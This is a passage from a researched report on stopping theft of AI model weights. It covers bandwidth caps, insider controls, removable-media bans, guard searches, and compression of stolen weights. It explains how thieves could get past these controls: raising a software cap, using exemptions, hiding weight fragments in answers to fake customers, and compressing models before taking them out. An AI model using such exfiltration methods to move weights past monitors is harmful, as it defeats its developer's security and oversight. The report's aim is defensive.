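| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.9 kb/s | 445 years | 45 years |
| 1 GB a month (one researcher) | 12 GB | 3 kb/s | 130 years | 13 years |
| 1% of the weights a year | 15.6 GB | 4 kb/s | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5% of the weights a year | 78 GB | 20 kb/s | 20 years | 2 years |

A rate of 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second. RAND describes it as about 100 bits per second and may have confused bits with bytes, but the error makes no practical difference.

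Monthly quotas offer less protection if several researchers work together. RAND suggests a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. At 1 GB a month each, 50 accounts can take out 600 GB a year, while a 1% cap would allow only 15.6 GB for Kimi K3. They could take out a tenth of that model in about three months. One attacker with 50 stolen passwords is easier to imagine than 50 colluding researchers. The total therefore needs a cap in addition to the personal quotas.

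At 20 kb/s, the SL4 limit is slower than a dial-up modem from the late 1990s. For Kimi K3, it would allow 214 MB a day, or about 107 million tokens at two bytes each. Compressing answers to 1 bit per token would raise that to 1.7 billion tokens. OpenAI's daily output in early 2024 would have needed 78 separately capped sites with that compression, or more than 1,200 at two bytes per token. An internal research team could probably work within an SL4 cap, but a consumer chatbot would need extraordinary compression or many sites.

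The most detailed plan for a cap comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. In the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that each occupy a single building. The enclaves sit within a larger network that has no connection to the outside. Hardware limits each enclave's outgoing traffic, so the cap holds even if nobody detects an attempted theft.

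The draft has each organization set its own rate, based on the size of its model and the attackers it fears. Thiergart and colleagues also write that an organization needs other controls unless its models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

They expect to meet the condition mainly by changing how people use the model. Their main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, where much of the model's value comes from internal work rather than from paying customers. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can sit inside the enclave, and the model's reasoning can stay there too. The strongest model might send out only a brief plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside then carry out. The cap is therefore much easier to work under than it would be for a public chatbot, but this approach has little to offer a company that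 wants to sell its best model to everyone.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about both the benefits and the costs of rate limits on outbound traffic. Some called them an extremely useful way to prevent theft and saw no serious obstacle to legitimate use. Others considered them ineffective and thought no organization could introduce them without severely harming legitimate use.

RAND doesn't say how many of its 32 interviewees took each side or what kind of service they had in mind. Judging by the arithmetic, both sides could be right about different systems. A laboratory with a few hundred researchers that keeps its model in-house can set a cap low enough that stealing the weights would take years. A company that sends out hundreds of gigabytes of answers a day from each site can't set such a low cap unless it first changes how it encodes them. Some skeptics may also have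 been thinking of ways around a cap, which matter more when the thief works for the company.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting uploads. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls first among the main additions to the company's security program. They are part of a set of more than 100 new controls. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed them.

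Egress controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic considered most of its other new measures established practice at security-conscious organizations, but described this one as more unusual and experimental. It didn't publish the maximum rate it allows, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

Anthropic described a different use of the cap from Greenblatt's strictest version. Copying such large weights causes unusual bandwidth use, which the security systems can detect and block. In 2025, the company hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed. It didn't claim to have reached that goal.

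A cap on outbound traffic can be far looser than RAND's 5% a year if the company can also detect theft, because the cap only has to make the theft take longer than detection does. If detection takes 30 days, the cap has to be below 4.8 Mb/s to keep a thief from taking Kimi K3's full file in that time, or below 0.48 Mb/s if a tenth of the weights would be enough for the thief. If detection takes about a year, as it did at the CIA, the cap has to be below 0.4 Mb/s for the full file. Faster detection therefore lets the company send out more legitimate traffic at the same risk.

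Anthropic also reported that setting the limits required its staff to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. A company could gain this benefit even if its cap was too high to stop anyone. Anthropic thought it might have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection in the longer term, and saw the bandwidth controls as a step toward that.

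### The ways around a cap

A cap on outgoing traffic stops an insider only if he can't get an exemption from it. The developer sometimes has to send out the entire file, for example after training a new version in one data center that several others will run. Under RAND's limit of 5% a year, one such transfer would use up 20 years of the allowance, so the developer needs a separate route.

The limit applies only to outbound traffic. A site that only runs the model for users has to receive the weights but never has to send them, so its outgoing connection can stay slow permanently. The exemptions mostly concern the sites where the company trains the model. Greenblatt suggested separate data centers for training, with even stricter limits, from which staff would physically carry the finished weights to the sites that run the model. Thiergart and colleagues likewise require encrypted physical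 media for any transfer too big for an enclave's cap. They acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data.

Physical transport keeps the fast network connection closed, but it creates a portable copy of the complete weights, which a thief would want. Encryption protects the copy as long as the person carrying it can't get the key.

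RAND wants several people to approve each authorized copy, including a senior figure such as the head of information security. The organization would record every copy, fix the number of copies in advance, and let no more than 20 people make them. If each person has a 98% chance of not being a thief, Nevo's illustrative figure, a group of 20 has about a 33% chance of including one. The thief would still have to persuade or deceive the people who approve the copy, but a plausible business reason might be enough, much as Snowden's colleague accepted his explanation for the full network drive.

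Exceptions also build up in ordinary work. An engineer might need to move a large log file during an outage, or a backup system might predate the cap. For an insider, one forgotten exception on a fast connection is more useful than any way of hiding data in permitted traffic. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. It didn't say how many there were or whether any affected the bandwidth limits.

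If the cap on outbound traffic is a software setting, a network engineer who manages it can raise it for a few hours and lower it again, and the change may look like routine maintenance. On a fast line, a few hours is more than enough time to copy the weights. This is a strong argument for enforcing the limit in hardware, as RAND proposes at SL4. Nobody can speed up a slow cable remotely, so a thief would have to replace it in the building, where cameras and colleagues may see him.

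Greenblatt wanted several independent devices to count the outgoing data, some of them built from entirely different hardware, so that an attacker who corrupts one still has to defeat the others. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the rule. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to authorize critical operations involving the protected models, and for staff to work in pairs in the secure areas. These measures are meant to stop one person from switching off the protection that the weights' size provides, though the measures themselves don't depend on that size.

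A working cap reduces the number of insiders who could steal the weights over the network from everyone who can read the whole file to those who can also grant themselves an exception, find an old one or change the limit. A company can watch this small group much more closely. The cap doesn't stop theft by people who can reach the machines in person, and Greenblatt explicitly excluded physical theft from his 25% estimate.

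### Which insiders did ASL-3 cover?

The ASL-3 standard behind Anthropic's 2025 protections covers "basic" insider risk, which the company defines as risk from people who have no access to systems that process model weights and can't request it. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access, and insiders compromised by a foreign state.

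The excluded group therefore contains the insiders who could most easily copy the weights, such as the administrators who load them onto servers. Basic insiders would first have to break into a system they have no right to use, like an outside hacker who has got hold of an employee's laptop. A bandwidth cap also works better against them than against other insiders, because they have no authority over it.

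Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires ASL-3 security once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's main worry is theft by individuals and groups without state backing, because it expected further testing to confirm that such a model would add little to what a capable state can already do.

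The argument is weaker for the other capability that triggers ASL-3 security, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher at Anthropic, because a state in a technological race would have obvious uses for it. Anthropic reserves its next security level, which would protect against theft by states, for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Sophisticated insiders still face controls, even though they are out of scope. Any Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key to identify themselves, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also promised to keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders, but it didn't claim that these measures would be enough to stop them.

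The definition later led to a public argument about cloud companies. Anthropic's models run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop or sell their own AI. A critic pointed out that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could get almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights. Anthropic had named corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 should withstand, so the critic thought Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

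A member of Anthropic's security staff replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and made no exceptions for cloud partners, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Another employee said the scenario was outside the policy's scope because it involved sophisticated insiders. He counted anyone with authorized access as an insider, whether or not Anthropic employed them. He also doubted these companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, and said he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups at this level of capability.

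The critic found this reading of "insider" unnatural and thought most people would take the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that counting everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from perhaps 50 or 100 to 2,000 or 3,000. The Anthropic employee disagreed because he didn't believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. He conceded that he had been thinking of access to the weights, while the policy refers to access to the systems that process them. He said he didn't know why it was worded that way and would push for a clearer version.

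The two sides were closer on how likely such a theft was. The critic saw about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he agreed that getting caught would cause an enormous scandal. He mainly objected that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

I think the critic has the better argument about the wording, because few readers would guess that a rival company's executive counts as an insider.

 

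How much file size hinders theft depends more on what the partners' staff can physically do than on the definition. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security controls, including insider threat protections and approval for access, though its summary of these requirements doesn't mention bandwidth limits. Even a strict cap would limit only what leaves over the network, so it wouldn't stop a technician from walking out with a drive.

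## Do bans on removable media and physical searches stop an insider?

A cap on outbound traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. In his proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt listed several physical attacks that would remain. Thieves could drill through the walls, staff could smuggle out storage, or somebody could plant a device during construction. He still considered forcing attackers to come to the building "a big win". That seems right for hackers in another country, who would first have to recruit or send someone, but it matters less for an insider, who may go there every day.

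A portable drive that can hold Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights is lighter than most phones. A company can forbid such devices, search people for them, or make sure nobody is alone with the machines. The U.S. government has tried device bans and two-person rules on its networks since 2008, and auditors have checked some of the results.

### The ban on thumb drives

In November 2008 the U.S. Strategic Command, which then oversaw the defense of military networks, banned thumb drives, memory cards and similar devices from Defense Department computers. According to Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010), the ban was a response to a worm that was spreading through military networks by copying itself from one drive to the next, not to leaks. Route Fifty called the ban unpopular and potentially unenforceable. *Military officials ease thumb drive flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) reports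 that people who had to move files looked for other ways to do it.

On February 12, 2010, after a fifteen-month ban, the command again allowed limited use of removable media. When a commentator described this as lifting the ban, the command replied in *Federal Times clarification USB policy* that strict limits remained and that staff could use only devices the government had bought and owned. Hoggatt (2010) reported that March, in *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*, that the Air Force was keeping its full ban until it had written its own procedures. The U.S. Army's *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now* told soldiers to wait until the Army had met the command's conditions.

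Chelsea Manning started copying data to CDs in January 2010, while the original ban was still in force. The ban mainly targeted flash memory, which had carried the worm, and her computer could still write discs.

### The orders after WikiLeaks

The Defense Department then disabled writing to removable media on most computers connected to its main classified network. Teresa Takai, the department's chief information officer, and Thomas Ferguson, a senior intelligence official, described the change to a Senate committee in March 2011 in their *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011). DVIDS, a military news service, reported that it covered nearly 90% of classified computers.

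The remaining tenth of machines could still write to removable media for operational reasons. New software on them reported every write and every unauthorized attempt in real time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). This is a sensible way to treat exceptions because someone with permission to copy still leaves a record, but it only stops a theft if somebody reads the report before the thief gets away with the data.

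The exceptions existed because, as the officials admitted, units in the field had come to depend too heavily on removable media. The emptywheel blog post *One Year After Collateral Murder Release, DOD's Networks Are Still Glaring Security* explains that these units had to share information with coalition partners, whose computers were on other networks. Manning had worked at a base in Iraq, so a unit like hers may well have had one of the better claims to an exemption.

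On October 7, 2011, President Obama extended the effort to the whole government with *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011). Every agency with a classified network had to put a senior official in charge of safeguarding its information, start an insider threat program and assess its own compliance. The order also created a steering committee and a government-wide Insider Threat Task Force.

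The White House's *Fact Sheet* listed removable media first among five areas in which agencies had already made progress. It reported that they had limited the number of users permitted to use such media, but it gave no figures. It also warned against undoing the progress made in sharing information since the attacks of September 2001. Both aims are reasonable, but each extra person who can move files between networks makes sharing easier and security weaker.

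The order made the Defense Department and the NSA jointly responsible for writing technical standards and assessing whether agencies complied. About nine months later, Edward Snowden began copying files at the NSA. Motherboard reported that when he left in 2013, the NSA itself had no reliable list of the people it had authorized to use removable media such as thumb drives.

### The NSA's two-person rule

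After the Snowden leaks, the NSA began 40 projects under the name Secure-the-Net, including two-person control. Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks, described the changes to AI Frontiers, whose article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data now require two authorized people to sign off. Another form of two-person control requires two people for access to data centers and machine rooms.

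Congress wanted to know whether the NSA had done all this. In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the 40 projects at four sites, choosing those that seemed most important for insider risk. The public version of the report redacts nearly all the numbers, but the findings are still readable.

| Project | Finding in August 2016 |
|---|---|
| New model with tiers of administrator access | Effective |
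| Count of system administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partial, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial, because it didn't cover all high-risk users |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective, and the number rose |
| Fewer people cleared to use removable media | Not effective, and the number rose |

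The unlocked racks weaken the two-person rule for rooms, because a person who gets past the door, or whose partner looks away, can reach the equipment. The inspectors also found that the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys.

The NSA could not show that it had reduced the number of people cleared to use removable media. It had kept the list by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before the Snowden leak. In January 2014 the agency made everyone reapply. It received fewer applications than its earlier estimate, so it declared the number reduced, but it couldn't document that estimate. The number of approved people then grew steadily over the next twelve months.

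The NSA took privileged access away from many people in 2013, but the inspector general's audit found that the number of privileged users rose again once people could re-enroll, and that the agency had counted the removals as a lasting reduction. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a short press summary, reported that the NSA had culled its system administrators, which gives a better impression than the audit does.

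The NSA's managers replied that they had been working in an emergency, that no single measure could remove the threat, and that their progress was a good news story. The inspector general accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk. But an organization under pressure can quickly fix its most serious weaknesses and still not know, three years later, how many people are allowed to copy files to a drive. An AI company that bans removable media would need to keep that count current, because the ban doesn't stop people with exemptions.

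### What got past the rules

Harold Martin kept hoarding until 2016, through the thumb-drive ban, the executive order and the first three years of the NSA's reforms. The CIA's development network still had no effective controls on removable media in 2016, five years after the White House put removable media at the top of its list. A ban on thumb drives wouldn't have affected Reality Winner, who carried out paper, or Jack Teixeira, a computer technician who typed out text and photographed pages.

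Paper is a much smaller risk for model weights, because Kimi K3's file is as large as 500 million pages of text. Under one of RAND's options for SL3, engineers can work freely with the weights inside a sealed room, but the computers have no outside connections and no electronic storage may enter or leave. RAND notes that this depends on people being able to carry out very little in their heads or on paper, and that keeping all digital devices out of the room may get harder over time.

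File size therefore makes a complete device ban more effective for weights than for documents, which an insider can also print, photograph or memorize. But a single drive that gets past the ban can hold the whole weight file, while one lapse with documents doesn't necessarily expose the entire archive.

### Physical protection by security level

RAND's measures for the building get much stricter from SL3 to SL5. Each level also includes everything from the levels below.

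| Level | Entry | Devices | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Every route from public space has at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints | The company disables USB ports for devices it hasn't approved | Frequent sweeps for intruders (for example hourly) and regular sweeps for unauthorized devices (for example monthly) |
| SL4 | No one person or pair can reach the protected machines without further approval, and staff log every entry | Nobody may bring laptops, phones or USB sticks inside or near the protected area | Testers try to defeat the physical security |
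| SL5 | Armed guards protect the area, and nobody works with the system alone | Staff physically remove or disable ports, cameras and antennas | Staff inspect every device in the isolated network, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |

A monthly sweep can find a device left behind, but it is unlikely to catch a thief who brings a drive in the morning and takes it home in the evening. Writing Kimi K3's 1.56 TB takes 26 minutes on a fast drive. RAND's general ban on devices near the weights starts only at SL4, although RAND designed SL3 with disgruntled employees in mind. SL3 relies mainly on software that keeps authorized users from reading the whole file, so a pocket drive is most useful to people who get around that software or run the machines it runs on.

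SL5 also limits what may leave on approved media. Several people have to review each transfer out of the isolated network, and each storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights, which would be 15.6 GB for Kimi K3. RAND suggests optical discs, and an ordinary 4.7 GB DVD would qualify. The full file would fill 332 of these DVDs, though it would fit on a single modern drive.

No more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network by any means, apart from authorized transfers of the weights in tamper-resistant hardware. At that rate, Kimi K3 would take 31 months to remove, or about three months if a tenth of the weights were enough. The limit allows 600 GB a year, or 38% of that file, much more than the 5% that RAND suggests for network output at SL4. The two limits would match for a 12 TB model. Perhaps RAND had larger models in mind, since it expected frontier models to keep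 growing. A company with a smaller file would need a lower monthly limit to stay within 5%.

### Searches at a single exit

Greenblatt imagined a data center with thick concrete walls and one entrance for people, power and data cables. Inside the walls, a metal shield would block radio signals. Builders could come and go freely until training started, though somebody could plant the device he worried about during that time. After that, nothing would leave except people, and guards would search and scan each person on the way out. He admitted that scanners might miss storage without metal in it, but thought that forcing thieves to find such devices would still help substantially.

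An exit search covers storage already inside the building, which a ban on bringing in devices does not. A technician doesn't need to smuggle in a drive if he can remove one from a server. But a thief with a large drive only has to get past the guards once.

Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds a hidden device 30% of the time. An insider carrying Kimi K3 on one 2 TB drive would get out 70% of the time. If he needed ten trips with smaller media, he would get through all ten less than 3% of the time. A mediocre search can therefore work well, but only if there are no large drives in the building. Greenblatt cites no data on how often real searches succeed.

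He also wanted staff to work in groups of five who watch each other at all times. The benefit of such rules depends on how many people a theft requires. At Nevo's 98% per person, a group of 20 technicians has a 33% chance of including at least one thief, but only a 6% chance of including two or more. If a theft needs two willing people, the 6% figure applies, and those two still have to find each other and work the same shift.

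This arithmetic understates the risk, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit two people on purpose, and one thief may only need a partner who is bored or easily fooled. But RAND cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data between 1985 and 2017, which found that in almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest. The study doesn't cover thieves who were never caught, and colleagues who noticed something didn't necessarily report it in time.

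### Whom the measures reach

A researcher who works from an office and never enters the data center isn't searched at its exit. She is held back instead by being unable to copy the file onto her own machine. RAND requires companies to keep weights on servers, and off laptops, from SL2 up. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some were much further behind. These were her own impressions and are now more than a year old. Where weights are still kept on laptops, a researcher can take a copy home without going through the data center's search.

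A remote administrator who can send the weights to a computer outside the guarded building can copy them to a drive there, away from the guards. The network cap and the physical search are each of limited use without the other, because the cap has to keep the file in the building and the search has to stop anyone from carrying it out on a drive.

A technician who repairs the machines is subject to nearly every control in the table, including the device ban, the inspections, the partner requirement and the search. He also has the best excuse for handling storage hardware. In a building full of drives, guards can't treat every drive as suspicious, so they need an inventory that shows where each one belongs and who last handled it.

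Failed and retired disks are hard to control because staff have to remove them as part of their job. If 1% of 10,000 drives fail each year, staff remove about two a week. A server drive can hold several terabytes, which is enough for a whole model if the operator stores the file in one piece. Under Greenblatt's rule that only people leave the site, the operator would have to keep dead drives on site or destroy them there, and could not return faulty parts to the manufacturer.

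Encryption is a cheaper way to protect old disks. RAND asks for encrypted weights, with the keys in a separate management system, from SL2 on. At SL5 there is no way to recover a lost key, so once the operator destroys every copy of a key, nobody should be able to read the disks encrypted with it. The person who handles the disks must not also manage the keys, and somebody has to verify that the encryption was switched on.

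### Costs and evidence

Guards are a small part of the cost. Staffing a checkpoint around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four full-time people before holidays and sick leave. A single entrance keeps the number of checkpoints down. Maintenance is more expensive, because a two-minute cable swap takes five people under Greenblatt's rule. He expected few visits, which could make this affordable. At SL5, staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even when they need it to find the fault that took the system down.

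The biggest drawback of these measures is probably the harm to research. RAND's interviewees mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Thiergart argued that the strict separation of teams typical of secret government programs would slow AI companies down prohibitively. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 wouldn't put the whole organization in a sealed facility, and that its rules would affect only small groups working directly on the frontier models. That answer is convincing if the company can build good interfaces for everyone else. If researchers keep needing exceptions, the small group under the strict rules will grow, much as the NSA's list of people cleared for removable media did.

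There is little evidence on whether these measures work. The inspector general checked whether the NSA had put its controls in place, not how many thefts they prevented. Major leaks are too rare for a useful comparison of the years before and after a ban, and investigators usually don't open a case on someone who gives up because a port is disabled. The Pentagon's software for reporting unauthorized write attempts could give a more direct measure, although many of those attempts were presumably mistakes.

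A company can test its own searches without waiting for better public data. RAND recommends that testers probe the building's security at SL3 and above, and that at SL4 a team start from the machines that hold the weights and look for ways to get information out. If testers tried to carry a dummy drive past the guards fifty times, the company would have at least a rough estimate of how often its searches work.

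## How far can compression shrink a stolen model?

Caps on traffic and limits on devices protect a small file less than a large one. At 1 bit per parameter, Mistral Large 4's weights would take 131 GB, which fits on a thumb drive. Developers already release large models at a little over 4 bits per parameter. A thief may be able to compress the weights further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to work as soon as it arrives.

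### Why a thief can compress harder than an operator

An operator compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, so the compressed model has to produce good answers immediately, and the processors have to unpack its weights fast enough to keep up with users. A thief needs the small file only while moving it. Afterwards he can take days to expand it to its original size, then train the damaged model to recover some of its lost performance.

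Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this helps. Rounding each weight separately can't get below 1 bit per weight, because even a choice between two values takes one bit, a point *ShamAN-Q* (2026) also makes about ordinary quantization. Brown and colleagues instead compressed weights in groups. If every group of 16 weights in a layer is replaced by an entry from a shared list of 256 typical groups, each group takes 8 bits, or half a bit per weight. This loses a lot of detail, which the later training has to make up for.

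The training can be cheap. The main experiment used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion the developer had used to train the model. The same share of the $78 million training cost that RAND cites for GPT-4 would be about $11,000. Nobody has shown that such a small share is enough for a frontier model. The thief would also need a training cluster, because training takes several times as much memory as running the model.

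### The test scores

Brown and colleagues compressed two of Alibaba's small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They retrained the larger one on only 50 million tokens. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gets about 25%. It also shows the loss on ordinary web text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The last column gives MMLU scores for AQLM, an established quantization method designed for running models.

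| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU | Loss | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 | |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 2.55 | |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 3.22 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits, AQLM reduced the small model to guessing, but the retrained copy lost only 1.6 points. Brown and colleagues also gave the same training to a model with random weights, and it scored 25.6, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

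But MMLU makes the copy look better than it is. The loss rose by 0.41, so the model gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average than before. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 293 configurations, found that lowering precision harms reasoning more than memorized knowledge. A thief who wants a model that can write software would care more about reasoning.

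The larger model did much worse. It lost 5 points at 3 bits, which is only about a fivefold compression, and 22 points at 1.52 bits, where it scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. AQLM matched the new method at 3 bits and came close at 2.26, so the new method had a clear advantage only at the lowest setting. Much of the loss may be due to the smaller training budget, a twentieth of the other model's, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the budget from that of the model's size.

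Brown and colleagues claim in their summary that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure rests on the small model at 1.15 bits per parameter, which is a 14-fold compression from 16 bits. Compressing 100-fold would leave 0.16 bits per parameter, and they tested neither Qwen2 model anywhere near that setting. The most compressed copy with a score was 28 times smaller than the original and scored 8 points lower. An earlier workshop version, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only "up to 16×".

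### The 160-fold figure

Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, may be compressible to 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than at 16 bits. That would shrink the file from 140 GB to less than 1 GB. They lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the Llama models, so this estimate, the most alarming in the paper, rests on reconstruction error (the average squared difference between the original and restored weights), which stayed very low.

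There is good reason to doubt that such a copy would work. Information theory shows that if any code stores independent random numbers from a bell curve using R bits each, the error is at least 2^(−2R) of their variance. That minimum is 6.3% at 2 bits, and *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) notes that the best current codes reach 6.9%. At 0.1 bits, the minimum is 87%, so the restored weights would hardly resemble the originals.

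Real weights are not fully independent, and a method that found strong regularities in them could beat this limit. But the error could also be low because individual weights tend to be smaller in larger networks, which makes the squared errors smaller too. Even a copy with every weight set to zero would have a low error by this measure, unless the researchers divided the error by the variance of the weights. Brown and colleagues were surprised that the error fell as models grew.

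Reconstruction error is an unreliable guide even at milder compression settings. *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had AI coding agents compress three open models. In 79 cases, an agent ranked two versions by a local measure, such as reconstruction error in part of the network, and later tested the complete models. The later test reversed the ranking in 17 of those cases.

Nobody seems to have reproduced the extreme compression independently. *Aggressive Compression Model Theft*, an entry in the software company Promptfoo's catalog of AI attacks, says no reproduction is documented.

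### Results on larger models

Other research from 2026 gives a better idea of how far large models can shrink, although it was done to make models cheaper to run. Most of it doesn't include the long retraining that a thief could carry out.

Zhong and colleagues had agents compress two models of about 120 billion parameters to fit within 32 GiB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. Each agent had eight hours and one graphics processor. For one model, the compressed version that best predicted the original's text scored 76.7% on a mix of math, programming and trivia questions, against 80.0% before compression. The equivalent version of the other model scored 78.7%, against 84.7%. Each score comes from only 150 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise. A simple uniform method scored about 5% at the same size, so skill matters a lot at this level of compression.

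The largest test is by Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*. They compressed Kimi-K2.5, an earlier trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, by setting half the weights in its experts to zero and storing the rest at 4 bits. With overhead, this comes to a little under 3 bits per expert weight. The model kept 96% of its average score over six tests. Its score on grade-school math fell from 94.4 to 88.7, so it made twice as many mistakes. Moonshot already distributes Kimi-K2.5 in a file of about 595 GB, or 4.8 bits per parameter, so this method shrinks that file by less than half.

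Long tasks expose compression damage that short tests miss. Kim compared versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that take an agent about 150 steps each. One existing 3-bit version scored within a point of the original on a math competition but completed only 63% as many programming tasks as the original. Kim's own 2.5-bit version did about as well as the original, completing 46 tasks to the original's 44. At 2 bits, it completed 33, and its math score fell from 97.7% to 86.0%.

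Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to compress. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) compressed models with up to 235 billion parameters to 1.58 bits per weight. It found that smaller models degraded more than larger ones, and mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones of similar size. The second finding matters because many large models, including Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4, are mixtures of experts.

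Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found the opposite effect of size for one narrow skill, picking the right name out of an earlier part of a sentence. They damaged the parts of the network responsible for this skill by similar amounts in models of different sizes. The rest of the network made up for the whole loss in a model with 410 million parameters, but about three quarters of the loss remained in one with 12 billion. Even the larger model is far from a frontier model, and the experiment involved no retraining, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings on small models carry over to large ones.

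Published work so far suggests that a model can be compressed to about 2.5 bits per parameter and stay close to the original, with noticeable losses at 2 bits. A thief with money for retraining might get a useful model at 1 bit. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for a fixed total number of bits, 4-bit models generally did well. So even if compression below 1 bit works, a thief who can take only 200 GB might do better with a smaller model at 4 bits than with the flagship at half a bit.

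### How much time compression saves

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft over the network would take. They imagined a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 TB at 16 bits. The thief has already taken over the servers and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake customers. The number of days is:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits and c the fraction that remains after compression. E is the output each user receives per day, N the number of fake users, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. For text alone, the paper assumes 10 pages a day per user (240,000 bits), 200,000 fake users and a share of one tenth. The thief then gets 4.8 billion bits, or 600 MB, a day.

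If the company has a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft on any given day, a thief who needs T days has a 0.999^T chance of finishing. The first and last rows of the table use the paper's settings, and the other rows apply the same assumptions to file sizes in between.

| Bits per parameter | Days needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 22% |
| 2.5 | 938 | 39% |
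| 2 | 750 | 47% |
| 1.15 | 431 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 188 | 83% |

Compression clearly matters, but the jump from 0.2% to 83% exaggerates what the new method adds. Ordinary 4-bit quantization, which was already available to thieves, cuts the 6,000 days by three quarters. Reaching 83% requires compressing the model to half a bit per parameter, slightly less than the setting at which the small Qwen2 model lost 8 points.

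The result also depends heavily on the chance of detection. If that chance is 0.1% a day, the company would take almost three years on average to notice 200,000 fake customers. If it is 1% a day, the most compressed theft succeeds only 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how heavier activity by the thief might raise that chance.

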